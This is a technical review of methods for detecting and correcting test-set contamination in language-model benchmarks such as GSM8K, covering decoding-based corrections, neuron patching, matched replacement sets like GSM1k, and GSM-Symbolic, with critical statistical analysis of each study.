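An update that changed nothing would have an expected fidelity of only 0.58 on such a question. Hou and colleagues found that two sampled runs of the same clean Llama 2 model disagreed on 19% of GSM8K questions.

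Sun and colleagues avoid this problem on the three multiple-choice benchmarks by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so repeating the test gives the same result. On GSM8K and RepliQA the models write out their answers, and Sun and colleagues do not specify whether those answers were sampled. The results suggest little randomness. Translating GSM8K questions into Chinese and back gave a fidelity of 0.985, which would be very unlikely if repeated runs disagreed as often as in Hou's test.

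Even with the randomness removed, the results are not stable. One of the 20 updates only puts an irrelevant web link in front of the question, yet its fidelity on GSM8K was 0.885, which means that a meaningless edit changed more than a tenth of the results. If a model can only just solve a question, any edit may change whether it answers correctly. Clean-Eval's fidelity on GSM8K was 0.831, only 0.054 lower than that of the meaningless edit.

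Resistance has a related weakness, because further training also changes results for reasons other than memory. After mild contamination, Falcon3-10B gained only 0.8 points on the original GSM8K questions, but 18.3% of its results changed, so about 9.6% of its answers went from wrong to right and 8.8% from right to wrong. Memorising the answers can explain the improvements but hardly the new errors. Averaged over the ten models, about 18% of the results improved and 7% got worse.

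The formula for resistance counts both directions as failures of the update method, but no rewording can prevent a model from losing correct answers because its weights have changed. This may partly explain why no method did much better than "no update" on GSM8K. Reporting the two directions separately would make the results easier to interpret.

Sun and colleagues mention probabilistic measures for future work. For benchmarks with graded scores, they suggest replacing the share of matching results with the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation would handle partial credit, but it would be 1 even if an update made the test harder and lowered the clean model's score on every question by the same amount.

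### Whether fine-tuning resembles leakage in pretraining

The mild recipe is meant to imitate a developer who accidentally lets test questions into the pretraining data, but the resemblance is loose. These models had already finished their general training and instruction tuning, copies of the benchmark made up 11% to 17% of the samples in the mixture, and the models were tested immediately afterward. A question that leaks by accident is usually a tiny part of the data, and a lot of other training may follow it.

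Later training can hide the effect of a leak. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small models a further round of pretraining on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K test questions near the start, and trained clean versions for comparison. The contaminated models' advantage was large just after exposure and had nearly vanished by the end of this pretraining. It returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, exceeding two points in all but one case. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting of benchmark questions during pretraining, although questions that appeared 144 times still gave a significant advantage.

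The type of later training may also affect how well reworked questions resist contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested their models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After fine-tuning, the leak gave an advantage on GSM8K but almost none on GSM-Plus. After reinforcement learning, it gave an advantage on both, though a smaller one on GSM-Plus.

They interpret this as a real gain in ability. Some of the gain could come from familiarity, since the GSM-Plus questions were adapted from GSM8K questions. But they saw a similar pattern in programming, where the second benchmark was not made from the first, which supports their view.

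Rewording can work much better on models that have only memorised text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included many copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With about 100 copies, accuracy on the original problems rose sharply to near its maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%, the same as without contamination.

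These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability, so they could only recite memorised answers. The models Sun and colleagues tested are at least nine times larger and can probably connect a reworded question with the one they memorised.

The low resistance of rewording in that study is therefore most relevant to capable models that were trained on the questions late, including those whose developers trained on a test deliberately. After an early, accidental leak, the inflation may be smaller and rewording may remove more of it. Sun and colleagues found that the methods that did well under mild contamination also did well under intensive contamination, but they produced both kinds by fine-tuning. They did not test models above 34 billion parameters and left larger frontier models to future work.

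## Keeping the questions and changing how the model answers

In the test by Sun and colleagues, the updates that did most to counter memorisation also changed which questions a clean model got right. Other methods avoid that problem by leaving every question unchanged and interfering with the model while it writes its answer, so that it has to work the answer out instead of reciting it.

These methods exploit the difference between two ways of producing text. In greedy decoding, the model always adds the token with the highest probability, so it gives the same answer every time. In sampling, its answers vary from run to run. After heavy training on a test question, the sampled answers vary much less, and many closely match the greedy answer.

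### TED: discarding suspicious samples

*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter called TED. It collects one greedy answer and 50 samples for each question. It then discards duplicates and any sample within two edits of the greedy answer, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The score is the accuracy of the remaining samples.

The paper's main ablation shows how this works as a model trains on the test questions more and more often:

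| Exposures to the test questions | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without TED (%) | 21.9 | 25.7 | 55.3 | 84.6 | 93.0 |
| Accuracy with TED (%) | 20.9 | 24.1 | 36.4 | 32.1 | 30.8 |

TED removes most of the inflation after 20 exposures, but less than half of it after one.

The argument for the filter is that near-identical long answers are suspicious, because if each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling the same 100 tokens again is about 0.6%. But for a 10-token answer the chance is about 60%. A model that can reliably write a one-line program will repeat itself without having memorised anything, and TED will discard its correct answers.

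Dong and colleagues also applied TED to the June and November 2023 versions of ChatGPT. Without TED, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 61.3% to 72.5% between the two versions. With TED, it rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. These figures can't be checked against a clean copy of ChatGPT because there isn't one.

A contaminated model's samples do not always cluster. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested Dong and colleagues' contamination detector, which looks for this clustering. Sela fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on ten copies of some GSM8K questions, three times over. When the training changed only a small adapter, the detector was right 51% of the time, where 50% is chance, while a test based on token probabilities reached 78%. When the training changed every weight, the detector reached 96%. Samples from larger models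 may cluster after less exposure. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Dong and colleagues found that exact matches became more than 20 times as common after a single exposure.

### LNE-Blocking: forbidding the first choice

In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) sought a method that works with greedy decoding and adjusts its strength to each question. Their method has four steps.

1. The model writes its greedy answer, and the program computes the average entropy of the N next-token distributions along the way. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token:

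   LNE = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i.
2. The program converts this into an estimate of contamination, 1 − LNE/2, which usually lies between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the estimate by a maximum for the task (4 for HumanEval, 7 for GSM8K) and rounds the result.
4. The model answers again, but it uses its second most probable token at each of that many positions at the start. After that it decodes greedily.

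On HumanEval, an average entropy of 0.5 gives 0.75 × 4, or three blocked tokens. Blocking does not always stop the model from giving the memorised answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model could not begin with "return", so it wrote the comment "# TODO" and then the same line of code as before.

LNE-Blocking brought the average score of heavily contaminated models fairly close to its clean value. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.5% on GSM8K before contamination, 99.3% after it, and 48.8% with LNE-Blocking. TED did badly on the same model, giving a score of 5.0% when the clean model scored 71.9% with sampling. This was probably because nearly all the correct samples resembled the greedy answer, so the filter kept mostly mistakes.

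The weak point of LNE-Blocking is the entropy estimate, because a model can be just as certain of an answer it worked out as of one it memorized. The HumanEval score of CodeGen-6B, which the researchers assumed to be clean, fell from 16.5% to 7.3%. When the score of Microsoft's small coding model Phi-1 fell from 52.4% to 27.4%, they suggested that the model might be overfitted. But CodeGen-6B lost a larger share of its score, so the drop is poor evidence that Phi-1 was overfitted.

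Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training for reasoning, may make the estimate even less reliable. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy distributions become sparse after such training. If a model's entropy is low on most tokens anyway, low entropy on a question is weak evidence that the model has seen it.

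### Patching the neurons behind the shortcut

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for the source of memorised answers inside the model. A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's layers that takes a numerical value, its activation, for each token. The researchers fine-tuned contaminated and uncontaminated copies of a base model and looked for neurons whose activations differed most between them. They also scored groups of 512 neurons by what happened when they replaced the activations with those of the base model:

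score = (accuracy lost by the contaminated copy) + 1 − (accuracy lost by the uncontaminated copy)

A high score means that the replacement lowers the contaminated copy's performance but not the other copy's. Replacing the activations of about 5,000 neurons, or 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B, was enough to make the two copies perform about equally well. To test a new model, the evaluator runs the base model alongside it and copies the base model's activations for those neurons into the new model at every token.

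After five exposures to half of the GSM8K test questions, Llama 2 7B scored 80.0% on them. Patching reduced this to 30.2%, compared with 18.5% for the base model. It reduced Mistral 7B's score from 88.7% to 45.6%, compared with 40.0% for the base model.

Patching pulls a model back towards its base, so it can also remove things the model learned legitimately. Llama 2 trained on GSM8K's separate training questions fell from 35.0% to 28.5% after patching. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lost points to familiarity with the question format. That may explain part of the drop, but the same training had raised accuracy on a different set of maths problems from 16.7% to 24.6%, so the model had probably improved at maths too.

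They also patched 19 public models and compared the GSM8K scores with results on the maths part of MixEval, a newer benchmark. The rank correlation was above 0.95, which they present as evidence that the patched scores are trustworthy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unpatched scores in their table already have a rank correlation of about 0.92 with MixEval.

The evidence on side effects conflicts. Zhu and colleagues found that patching their Llama 2 models changed accuracy on MMLU by less than two points. *When Benchmarks Leak* reports tests of three models that were contaminated on either MMLU or TruthfulQA and tested on the other benchmark, where there was no leak to correct. Patching changed accuracy by 6 to 26 points, and TED by 1 to 11. The paper's own method, which slightly alters the numerical representation of the question, changed accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but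 it needs a less contaminated reference model and access to the model's internals.

### RailCap: capping the memorised path

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou and colleagues object that all these methods act on an initial guess about where the contamination is. Their alternative, RailCap, checks for signs of recitation while the model is writing.

RailCap first records the greedy answer. It then samples new answers and checks at every step whether the last four tokens also occur in a row in the greedy answer. If they do, the sample is back on the greedy path, and RailCap lowers the probability of the next token on that path to that of the runner-up. Suppose the next token has a probability of 90%, the runner-up 6% and all others together 4%. After capping and rescaling, the first two have 37.5% each. The sample may leave the path at that point, and if it returns, RailCap applies the cap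 again.

The runner-up is a sensible choice because, where the clean and contaminated versions of Llama 2 ranked different tokens first, the clean model's top token was the contaminated model's runner-up about half the time. Banning the memorised token worked less well than capping it, since that token is sometimes the right one.

### A zero gap with no question restored

Most of the results above compare average accuracies, so a method looks successful if the treated model's average is close to the clean model's. Hou and colleagues reject this measure, although three of them also wrote the LNE-Blocking paper, which used it.

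They start from the solve probability, the chance that one sampled response to a question is correct. They estimate it by sampling 50 responses and counting the correct ones. For each question q, the error that remains after treatment is:

Δ(q) = solve probability of the treated model − solve probability of the clean model

The old measure averages these errors and then takes the absolute value. Suppose a method leaves half the questions too low by d and the other half too high by d. The average is (−d + d)/2 = 0, which looks perfect even though every question is off by d. Taking absolute values before averaging correctly gives d. Sun and colleagues had a similar reason for defining fidelity and resistance question by question.

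A method that makes a weak model fail everything still scores well on a plain average of absolute errors. The clean Llama 2 failed nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions on every attempt, and such a method would have an average error of 0.219, compared with 0.379 for the untreated contaminated model.

Hou and colleagues therefore sort the questions into 50 strata by the clean model's solve probability, average the errors within each stratum, and then average the strata:

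SA-PPG = (1/B) Σ_b [ (1/n_b) Σ_{q in b} |Δ(q)| ]

B is the number of strata that contain any questions, and n_b is the number of questions in stratum b. The name stands for "stratified aggregate of per-question probability gaps", and lower scores are better. Failing every question now scores 0.490, worse than the 0.326 for no treatment, because the hopeless questions count as only one stratum.

Weighting each stratum equally lets a few questions have a large influence on the result, because the other 49 strata contain only about 20 questions each on average. Even a perfect method would not score 0, because estimates from 50 samples are noisy. Two batches from the same clean model differed by 0.041 per question when all questions had equal weight. When each stratum has equal weight instead, the noise is about 0.06 by a rough calculation.

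### The methods under both measures

For the comparison, Hou and colleagues trained models on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, mixed with general instructions, for five passes. They then tested them on all 1,319. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Gap in average accuracy | SA-PPG |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| TED | 0.281 | 0.325 |
| Shortcut-neuron patching | 0.181 | 0.248 |
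| LNE-Blocking | 0.024 | 0.293 |
| RailCap | 0.073 | 0.191 |

LNE-Blocking is nearly perfect by the old measure but only slightly better than doing nothing by the new one. It left the scores on some questions too high and pushed others too low, by amounts that average 0.104 and 0.084 over the whole test, and these errors almost cancelled out.

RailCap had the lowest SA-PPG here and in the other five settings, which covered Gemma-4-E2B, Pythia-12B and models trained on paraphrased versions of the questions. But it reduced SA-PPG by only 18% to 41%, so most of the discrepancy remained. LNE-Blocking did worse than no treatment on all three models when they had been trained on paraphrases. An independent comparison would be useful, because the same people designed SA-PPG and RailCap, and they ran LNE-Blocking with sampling although it was built for greedy decoding.

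### Using these methods on real models

The main advantage of this approach is that the questions, reference answers and difficulty stay the same, so nobody has to check thousands of rewrites for mistakes. However, the corrected scores are not directly comparable with old ones, because changing how the model answers can also lower an uncontaminated model's score.

Limited access to models can make these methods hard to use. TED needs only the model's text output, but it requires 51 answers per question. LNE-Blocking and RailCap need control over the choice of each token, which companies selling access to closed models rarely allow. Patching needs the model's weights and its base model, and finding the neurons took about 78 hours on three high-end GPUs for each model architecture.

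The validation is also narrow. In all these experiments the researchers contaminated small open models on purpose, mostly by fine-tuning or short continued training on the test questions. Computing SA-PPG requires a clean model, so researchers can use it to rank methods in the laboratory but not to check whether a method worked on a model that somebody else trained. TED, LNE-Blocking and RailCap all act on the wording of the answer, so a model that has memorized only the final answer could still give it after writing a new chain of reasoning.

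*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the model's answers unchanged and correcting the score afterwards. A developer would add some test questions to the training data at known rates, then use them to learn how strongly memorisation affects the model's results. In simulations with pairs of models, one contaminated and one not, the corrected scores were better estimates than the raw ones. The method requires the developer to plan for contamination before training begins.

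## Writing a matched replacement set: GSM1k and retro-holdouts

An evaluator can have people write a second test to the same recipe and keep it private, instead of altering the old questions or the way a model answers. A lower score on the private test suggests that the public score was inflated, but only if the two tests are equally hard, so most of the work is showing that they match. The two attempts described here date from 2024, and their model scores are now out of date.

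### How GSM1k copied GSM8K's recipe

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a new set of problems matched to GSM8K. They worked at Scale AI, a company that hires people to produce and label data, and took the idea from a 2019 study that rebuilt two image-recognition tests. GSM1k had 1,250 problems in an earlier version of the paper and has 1,205 in the latest.

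Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and, without using a chatbot, wrote a new one that took the same number. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he has to sell them at $44 each. A second annotator solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the two disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit.

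The researchers then matched or compared the two sets on five properties:

| Property | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Ask for short and long problems in GSM8K's proportions | Approximate, because the step counts come from inconsistently formatted solutions |
| Size of answers | Discard problems until the two distributions look alike | The new answers had been slightly larger |
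| Appearance | 19 annotators look for the one GSM1k problem among five | Right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts (chance is 20%) |
| Difficulty for people | 14 annotators solve as many problems as they can in 15 minutes | 4.07 on GSM8K, 4.36 on GSM1k |
| Difficulty for clean models | GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, trained on older data, take both tests | Minimal difference |

These checks rule out a gross mismatch but not a small one. Guessing would produce a result as high as 21.83% about 6% of the time. With 14 people and a standard deviation of about one problem, the timed test could not have detected a 5% difference in difficulty. GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so it would have scored about the same on a much harder set.

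The quality control could also have made GSM1k slightly too easy, because it removed problems that a second person got wrong. That would hide some of the inflation in GSM8K scores.

### The gaps, and how they shrank

The latest version covers about 60 models and reports gaps of up to 8 percentage points. An earlier version reported up to 13. Several of the most striking gaps shrank by half or more (accuracy in percent, GSM8K → GSM1k):

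| Model | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 85.9 → 76.0 | 87.2 → 84.6 |
| Phi-3 mini (4k) | 78.2 → 68.4 | 78.8 → 74.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.0 → 71.8 | 79.0 → 76.8 |
| Xwin-Math 7B | 52.9 → 42.8 | 55.2 → 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 → 69.0 | 75.2 → 69.0 |

Mistral Small's scores imply about 898 correct answers out of 1,250 in the earlier version and about 925 out of 1,205 in the latest. Removing 45 questions cannot increase the number of correct answers, so some of the other questions, their reference answers or the test runs must have changed too. A fault in a replacement set can look like contamination because it lowers scores on the new test only.

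The earlier version singled out Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models because nearly every size and release did worse on GSM1k. In the latest figures, nine of the ten Mistral models still do worse, but by only 0.9 to 3.5 points. For a model with 75% accuracy, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 3.4 points 95% of the time. Seven of the ten results are not individually significant, so the case depends on how consistently the Mistral models do worse.

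The strongest models of the time showed almost no gap. From GSM8k to GSM1k, GPT-4 went from 91.1% to 92.3%, GPT-4o from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus from 80.2% to 82.4%. Either these models could solve new problems regardless of what they had memorised, or their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model had no gap and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

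The near-zero gaps are also some of the best evidence that GSM1k is not much harder than GSM8K. They are less informative about middling models, because a small increase in difficulty lowers scores most when a model can only just solve many of the problems. But Llama 2 70B and Xwin-Math 7B both got 55.2% on GSM8K, and on GSM1k Llama 2 70B lost 0.8 points while Xwin-Math 7B lost 6.0. A general difference in difficulty would not easily explain why one model lost so much more than the other.

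The choice of prompt can also change whether a model appears to do better or worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The standard prompt contains five solved GSM8K problems, and an alternative uses solved problems from elsewhere. DeepSeek-Math 7B RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but 76.0% and 69.6% with the alternative. The scores with the standard prompt are probably low because the grading program marks correct answers wrong when they are in an unexpected format.

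### Memorised text explains only part of the gap

To find out whether memorisation was behind the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8K test set:

(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters, which makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation is 0.36 in the latest version of the paper and was 0.32 in an earlier one. The earlier abstract labels the figure r², but the p-value of 0.03 in the text fits a plain correlation better. On that reading, the latest figure means that the likelihoods account for only about an eighth of the variation in how the models rank by gap.

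In the earlier version, the exceptions were Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on maths, had the largest gap of any model but a fairly low likelihood. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded GSM8K's chains of reasoning without necessarily including the problems. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and hardly any gap, even though they are known to have trained on several GSM8K problems.

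Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it by collecting similar practice problems or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. A gap between scores on matched tests reflects all of these effects, so it is evidence of an inflated score but not necessarily of contamination.

Nor does a gap mean that a model cannot reason. Phi-3 mini still solved about three quarters of the GSM1k problems.

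### Retro-holdouts: testing whether the match is good enough

A holdout is a random part of a dataset that developers keep out of training and use for a final check. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) describe how to make a "retro-holdout", a holdout created years after the rest of the dataset came out. Writers draw an original question at random and, without using language models, write a new one on a similar topic with similar syntax. They avoid anything discovered since the original came out and include similar kinds of mistakes.

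The new set counts as "sufficiently indistinguishable" if four statistical tests all fail to find a difference at the 5% level. The researchers applied the method to TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, and called the new set Retro-Misconceptions. One question in TruthfulQA is about when brain plasticity stops, and age 25 is among the wrong options.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models with training data from before TruthfulQA take both tests | Scores differ by 1.2 to 3.3 points, with margins of error from 2.8 to 8.0 |
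| Machine classifier | BERT, a small language model, learns to tell the sets apart and then sorts unseen questions | 53.7% correct (chance is 50%) |
| Similarity of meaning | Compare how alike the questions within a set are with what random reshuffling would give | p = 6.7% for the original set |
| Human judgement | 23 people pick the new question out of three, 230 times in all | 31.3% correct (chance is 33.3%) |

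Old models are weak, so the researchers gave them extra help in the difficulty test, such as worked examples or more than one guess. They explain why with the example of a schoolchild who takes two maths exams, one covering kindergarten to the end of high school and the other replacing the high-school part with university maths. The second exam is harder, but the child scores the same on both because the high-school and university questions are all too hard for them.

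Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models and found gaps of up to 16 points. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. GPT-4 had no gap on GSM1k. A plausible reason for the difference is that a strong model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem, but knowing that one popular belief is false doesn't help it much with another.

They also ran their tests on 50 published GSM1k problems. BERT could distinguish these from GSM8K problems to a small but significant extent, and the similarity test gave p = 3.0%. We can't conclude much about the final GSM1k from these results, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the latest version of their paper that a previous version mistakenly included some problems from a non-final set. A recognisable difference in style also doesn't prove that the problems are harder.

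### The argument from one distribution

The reasoning behind both projects is the same, and Haimes and colleagues make it explicit. Treat the public and the new questions as random draws from two distributions. Suppose that, with 99.5% confidence, a model's accuracy on the public sample is within u₁ of its accuracy over the whole distribution, and that the same holds for the new sample with a margin of u₂. If the two distributions are identical and the model has had no contact with either sample, then with 99% confidence

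|public accuracy − new accuracy| ≤ u₁ + u₂

A larger gap must come from direct or indirect exposure to the public questions. If the distributions differ, however, the gap is a sum of three things:

gap = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty + chance

More questions reduce the role of chance, but they do nothing about a difference in difficulty.

The weak premise is that the distributions are identical. A test on a small sample can miss a real difference, which makes the four-test rule easier to pass. For two of the three old models, the margin of error was at least 7.4 points, so the test could have missed a difference of several points in difficulty. It would be safer to require evidence that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. The writers also revised their questions using a BERT classifier and the same similarity measure that the tests use, so passing those two tests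 is weaker evidence than it would be for a set written without those tools.

Some benchmarks were built with methods that can no longer be repeated. TruthfulQA filtered many of its questions through a version of GPT-3 and discarded those the model answered correctly. That model is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues could reproduce only the unfiltered questions, and the set they released covers only the misconceptions category.

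A replacement set could also be harder for modern models because it was written later. If TruthfulQA already covered the best-known misconceptions, later writers had to use more obscure ones. A modern model trained on a lot of text about the famous misconceptions would then score lower on the new set, even if it had never seen TruthfulQA. Older, weaker models might do equally badly on both sets, so testing them would not reveal the problem.

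In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) calls GSM1k a "commissioned twin" and regards its match as approximate. Braun thinks the only exact method is to split one pool of questions at random before training, which requires control over the training. Benchmark makers can get close by withholding a random part of a new benchmark from the start, but it is too late to do this for benchmarks already released in full. Haimes and colleagues recommend withholding a part, and retiring the benchmark once a significant gap appears between scores on the public and withheld parts.

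### How long a replacement stays clean

GSM1k cost about $180,000 in payments to annotators, or roughly $149 a problem including checks. Zhang and colleagues kept the set private apart from 50 printed examples, but they had to send the problems to companies whose models run only on the companies' own servers. In case the problems leaked, they kept a few finished ones out of the set. Scale Labs also used GSM1k for its own public evaluations.

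The researchers promised to release the full set once three open models of different origins reached 95%, or by the end of 2025 if that came first. The latest version of the paper moved that deadline up to June 2025. Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists a set of between 1,000 and 10,000 items, with a file from around March 2025. Its terms are unclear, as the licence field in that file is empty and Braun wrote in August 2026 that GSM1k is "not redistributable at all". Models trained since early 2025 may have seen the problems.

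Retro-Misconceptions expired even sooner. Parts of it were on the web by January 2024, before the paper came out later that year, and Haimes and colleagues consider it reliable only for models whose training data end before that January.

A new matched replacement for GSM8K would probably show little score inflation in the strongest models. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 such models fresh, template-generated variants of GSM8K problems, and average accuracy rose by 0.35 points. The variants keep each problem's calculation, so they are a narrower test than GSM1k, but the result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for the best models of 2024.

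## Resampling names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its re-examination

Replacement sets such as GSM1k need hundreds of newly written problems, and they lose their value once they leak. Templates are easier to renew because a program can fill their slots with new names and numbers whenever an evaluator wants a fresh test. The best-known template benchmark is GSM-Symbolic, which a team mostly from Apple made from GSM8K problems in 2024. It attracted a lot of attention because the team took its results as a sign that language models cannot really reason.

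### How a problem becomes a template

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and wrote a template for each. In one of the original problems, Sophie gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. The problem gives the new total number of toys and asks how many balls were in the tube. The table shows the template for this problem and one variant it produced.

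| Slot | Original | Allowed values | A variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | A list of common names | Valeria |
| Relative | Nephew | Nephew, cousin or brother | Nephew |
| Building blocks (x) | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals (y) | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings (z) | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

The numbers also have to satisfy the constraint x + y + z + answer = total. Other templates require one number to be divisible by another so that the answer is a whole number.

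A program checked that the original numbers satisfied each template's constraints and gave the original answer. People then read ten random variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

### Functional MATH, an earlier version of the idea

Some months earlier, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) had done something similar in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH as short programs. Each program has one function that draws the inputs, one that writes the question and one that computes the answer.

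For example, a MATH problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a string of 6 to 16 letters that contains two E's. For n letters the answer is (n − 2)/n, which gives 5/7 for the original. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three variants. The researchers kept the programs private and planned to publish a new set of variants every month.

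They reported "reasoning gaps" of 58% to 80%. These figures sound devastating, but the measure is very harsh, because a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves the original and all three variants:

gap = 1 − (share solved in all four versions) / (share of originals solved)

Suppose a model has never seen any of the problems and has a 70% chance of solving each version of each problem. It solves 70% of the originals, but it solves all four versions of only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the problems. Its gap is then 66%, even though memorization plays no part. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models without prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they expected better prompting to reduce the gaps.

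### What happened to the scores

GSM-Symbolic avoids this problem by averaging accuracy over the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variants from each template and arranged the 5,000 questions as 50 tests of 100, with one variant of every original in each test. They gave these to 25 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, plus four from OpenAI. They included eight solved problems in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

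GSM-Symbolic also introduces harder versions of the problems, with one or two added clauses, and another version with an added clause that should make no difference to the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models, all now old.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
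| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, 22 of the 25 models did worse with new names and numbers, although the researchers write that all of them did. The median change was a fall of 5.9 points. Both Llama 3 8B models and o1-mini did better, with gains ranging from slight to considerable. Accuracy stayed closer to its original level when the researchers changed only the names, and fell further when they changed the numbers. They suggest contamination as one explanation for the falls.

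GSM-Symbolic also emphasises how much accuracy varied among the 50 tests. Gemma 2 9B's best result was more than 12 points above its worst, although the problems required the same steps each time.

### Harder problems and irrelevant facts

In one of the problems, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause that gives a 25% discount on any bill above $10 changes it to $18.

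Because of the extra work, the lower scores on these versions are poor evidence of memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead see a clue in the speed of the decline, since each added clause lowered accuracy by more than the one before, while the number of reasoning steps grew roughly linearly. If a model made errors at a constant rate per step, each step would remove about the same fraction of its correct answers, but Gemma 2 9B's losses were much more uneven. The researchers concede, however, that a clause does not always add exactly one step, and applying a conditional discount may be harder than adding another price.

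The version with an irrelevant clause is called GSM-NoOp, after the "no-op", a computer instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The extra clause greatly reduced every model's accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Llama 3 8B did no better when shown eight solved variants of the same problem without the extra clause.

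Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and that the models instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. In their conclusion they are a little more cautious, describing the models' reasoning as fragile and perhaps closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logic.

This claim goes much further than suggesting contamination. Contamination would not explain how the models solved the new problems, and most models still solved many of them.

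### One hundred originals are not many

A model that gets 90% of 100 questions right has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 points, so chance can easily move its score by up to 6 points in either direction. That is as large as the typical fall in the study.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant because their test treated the score on the original questions as an exact number. Phi-3-mini's 50 variant scores average 80.7% with a standard deviation of 2.94, so the standard error of the average is 2.94/√50, or 0.42. The original score of 85% is about ten standard errors above that average. But the 85% comes from only 100 answers and has its own standard error of about 3.6 points, so a difference of 4.3 points could easily be due to chance.

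Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They compared the two scores with a test that allows for chance variation in both. Only three of the 25 models (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1) did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

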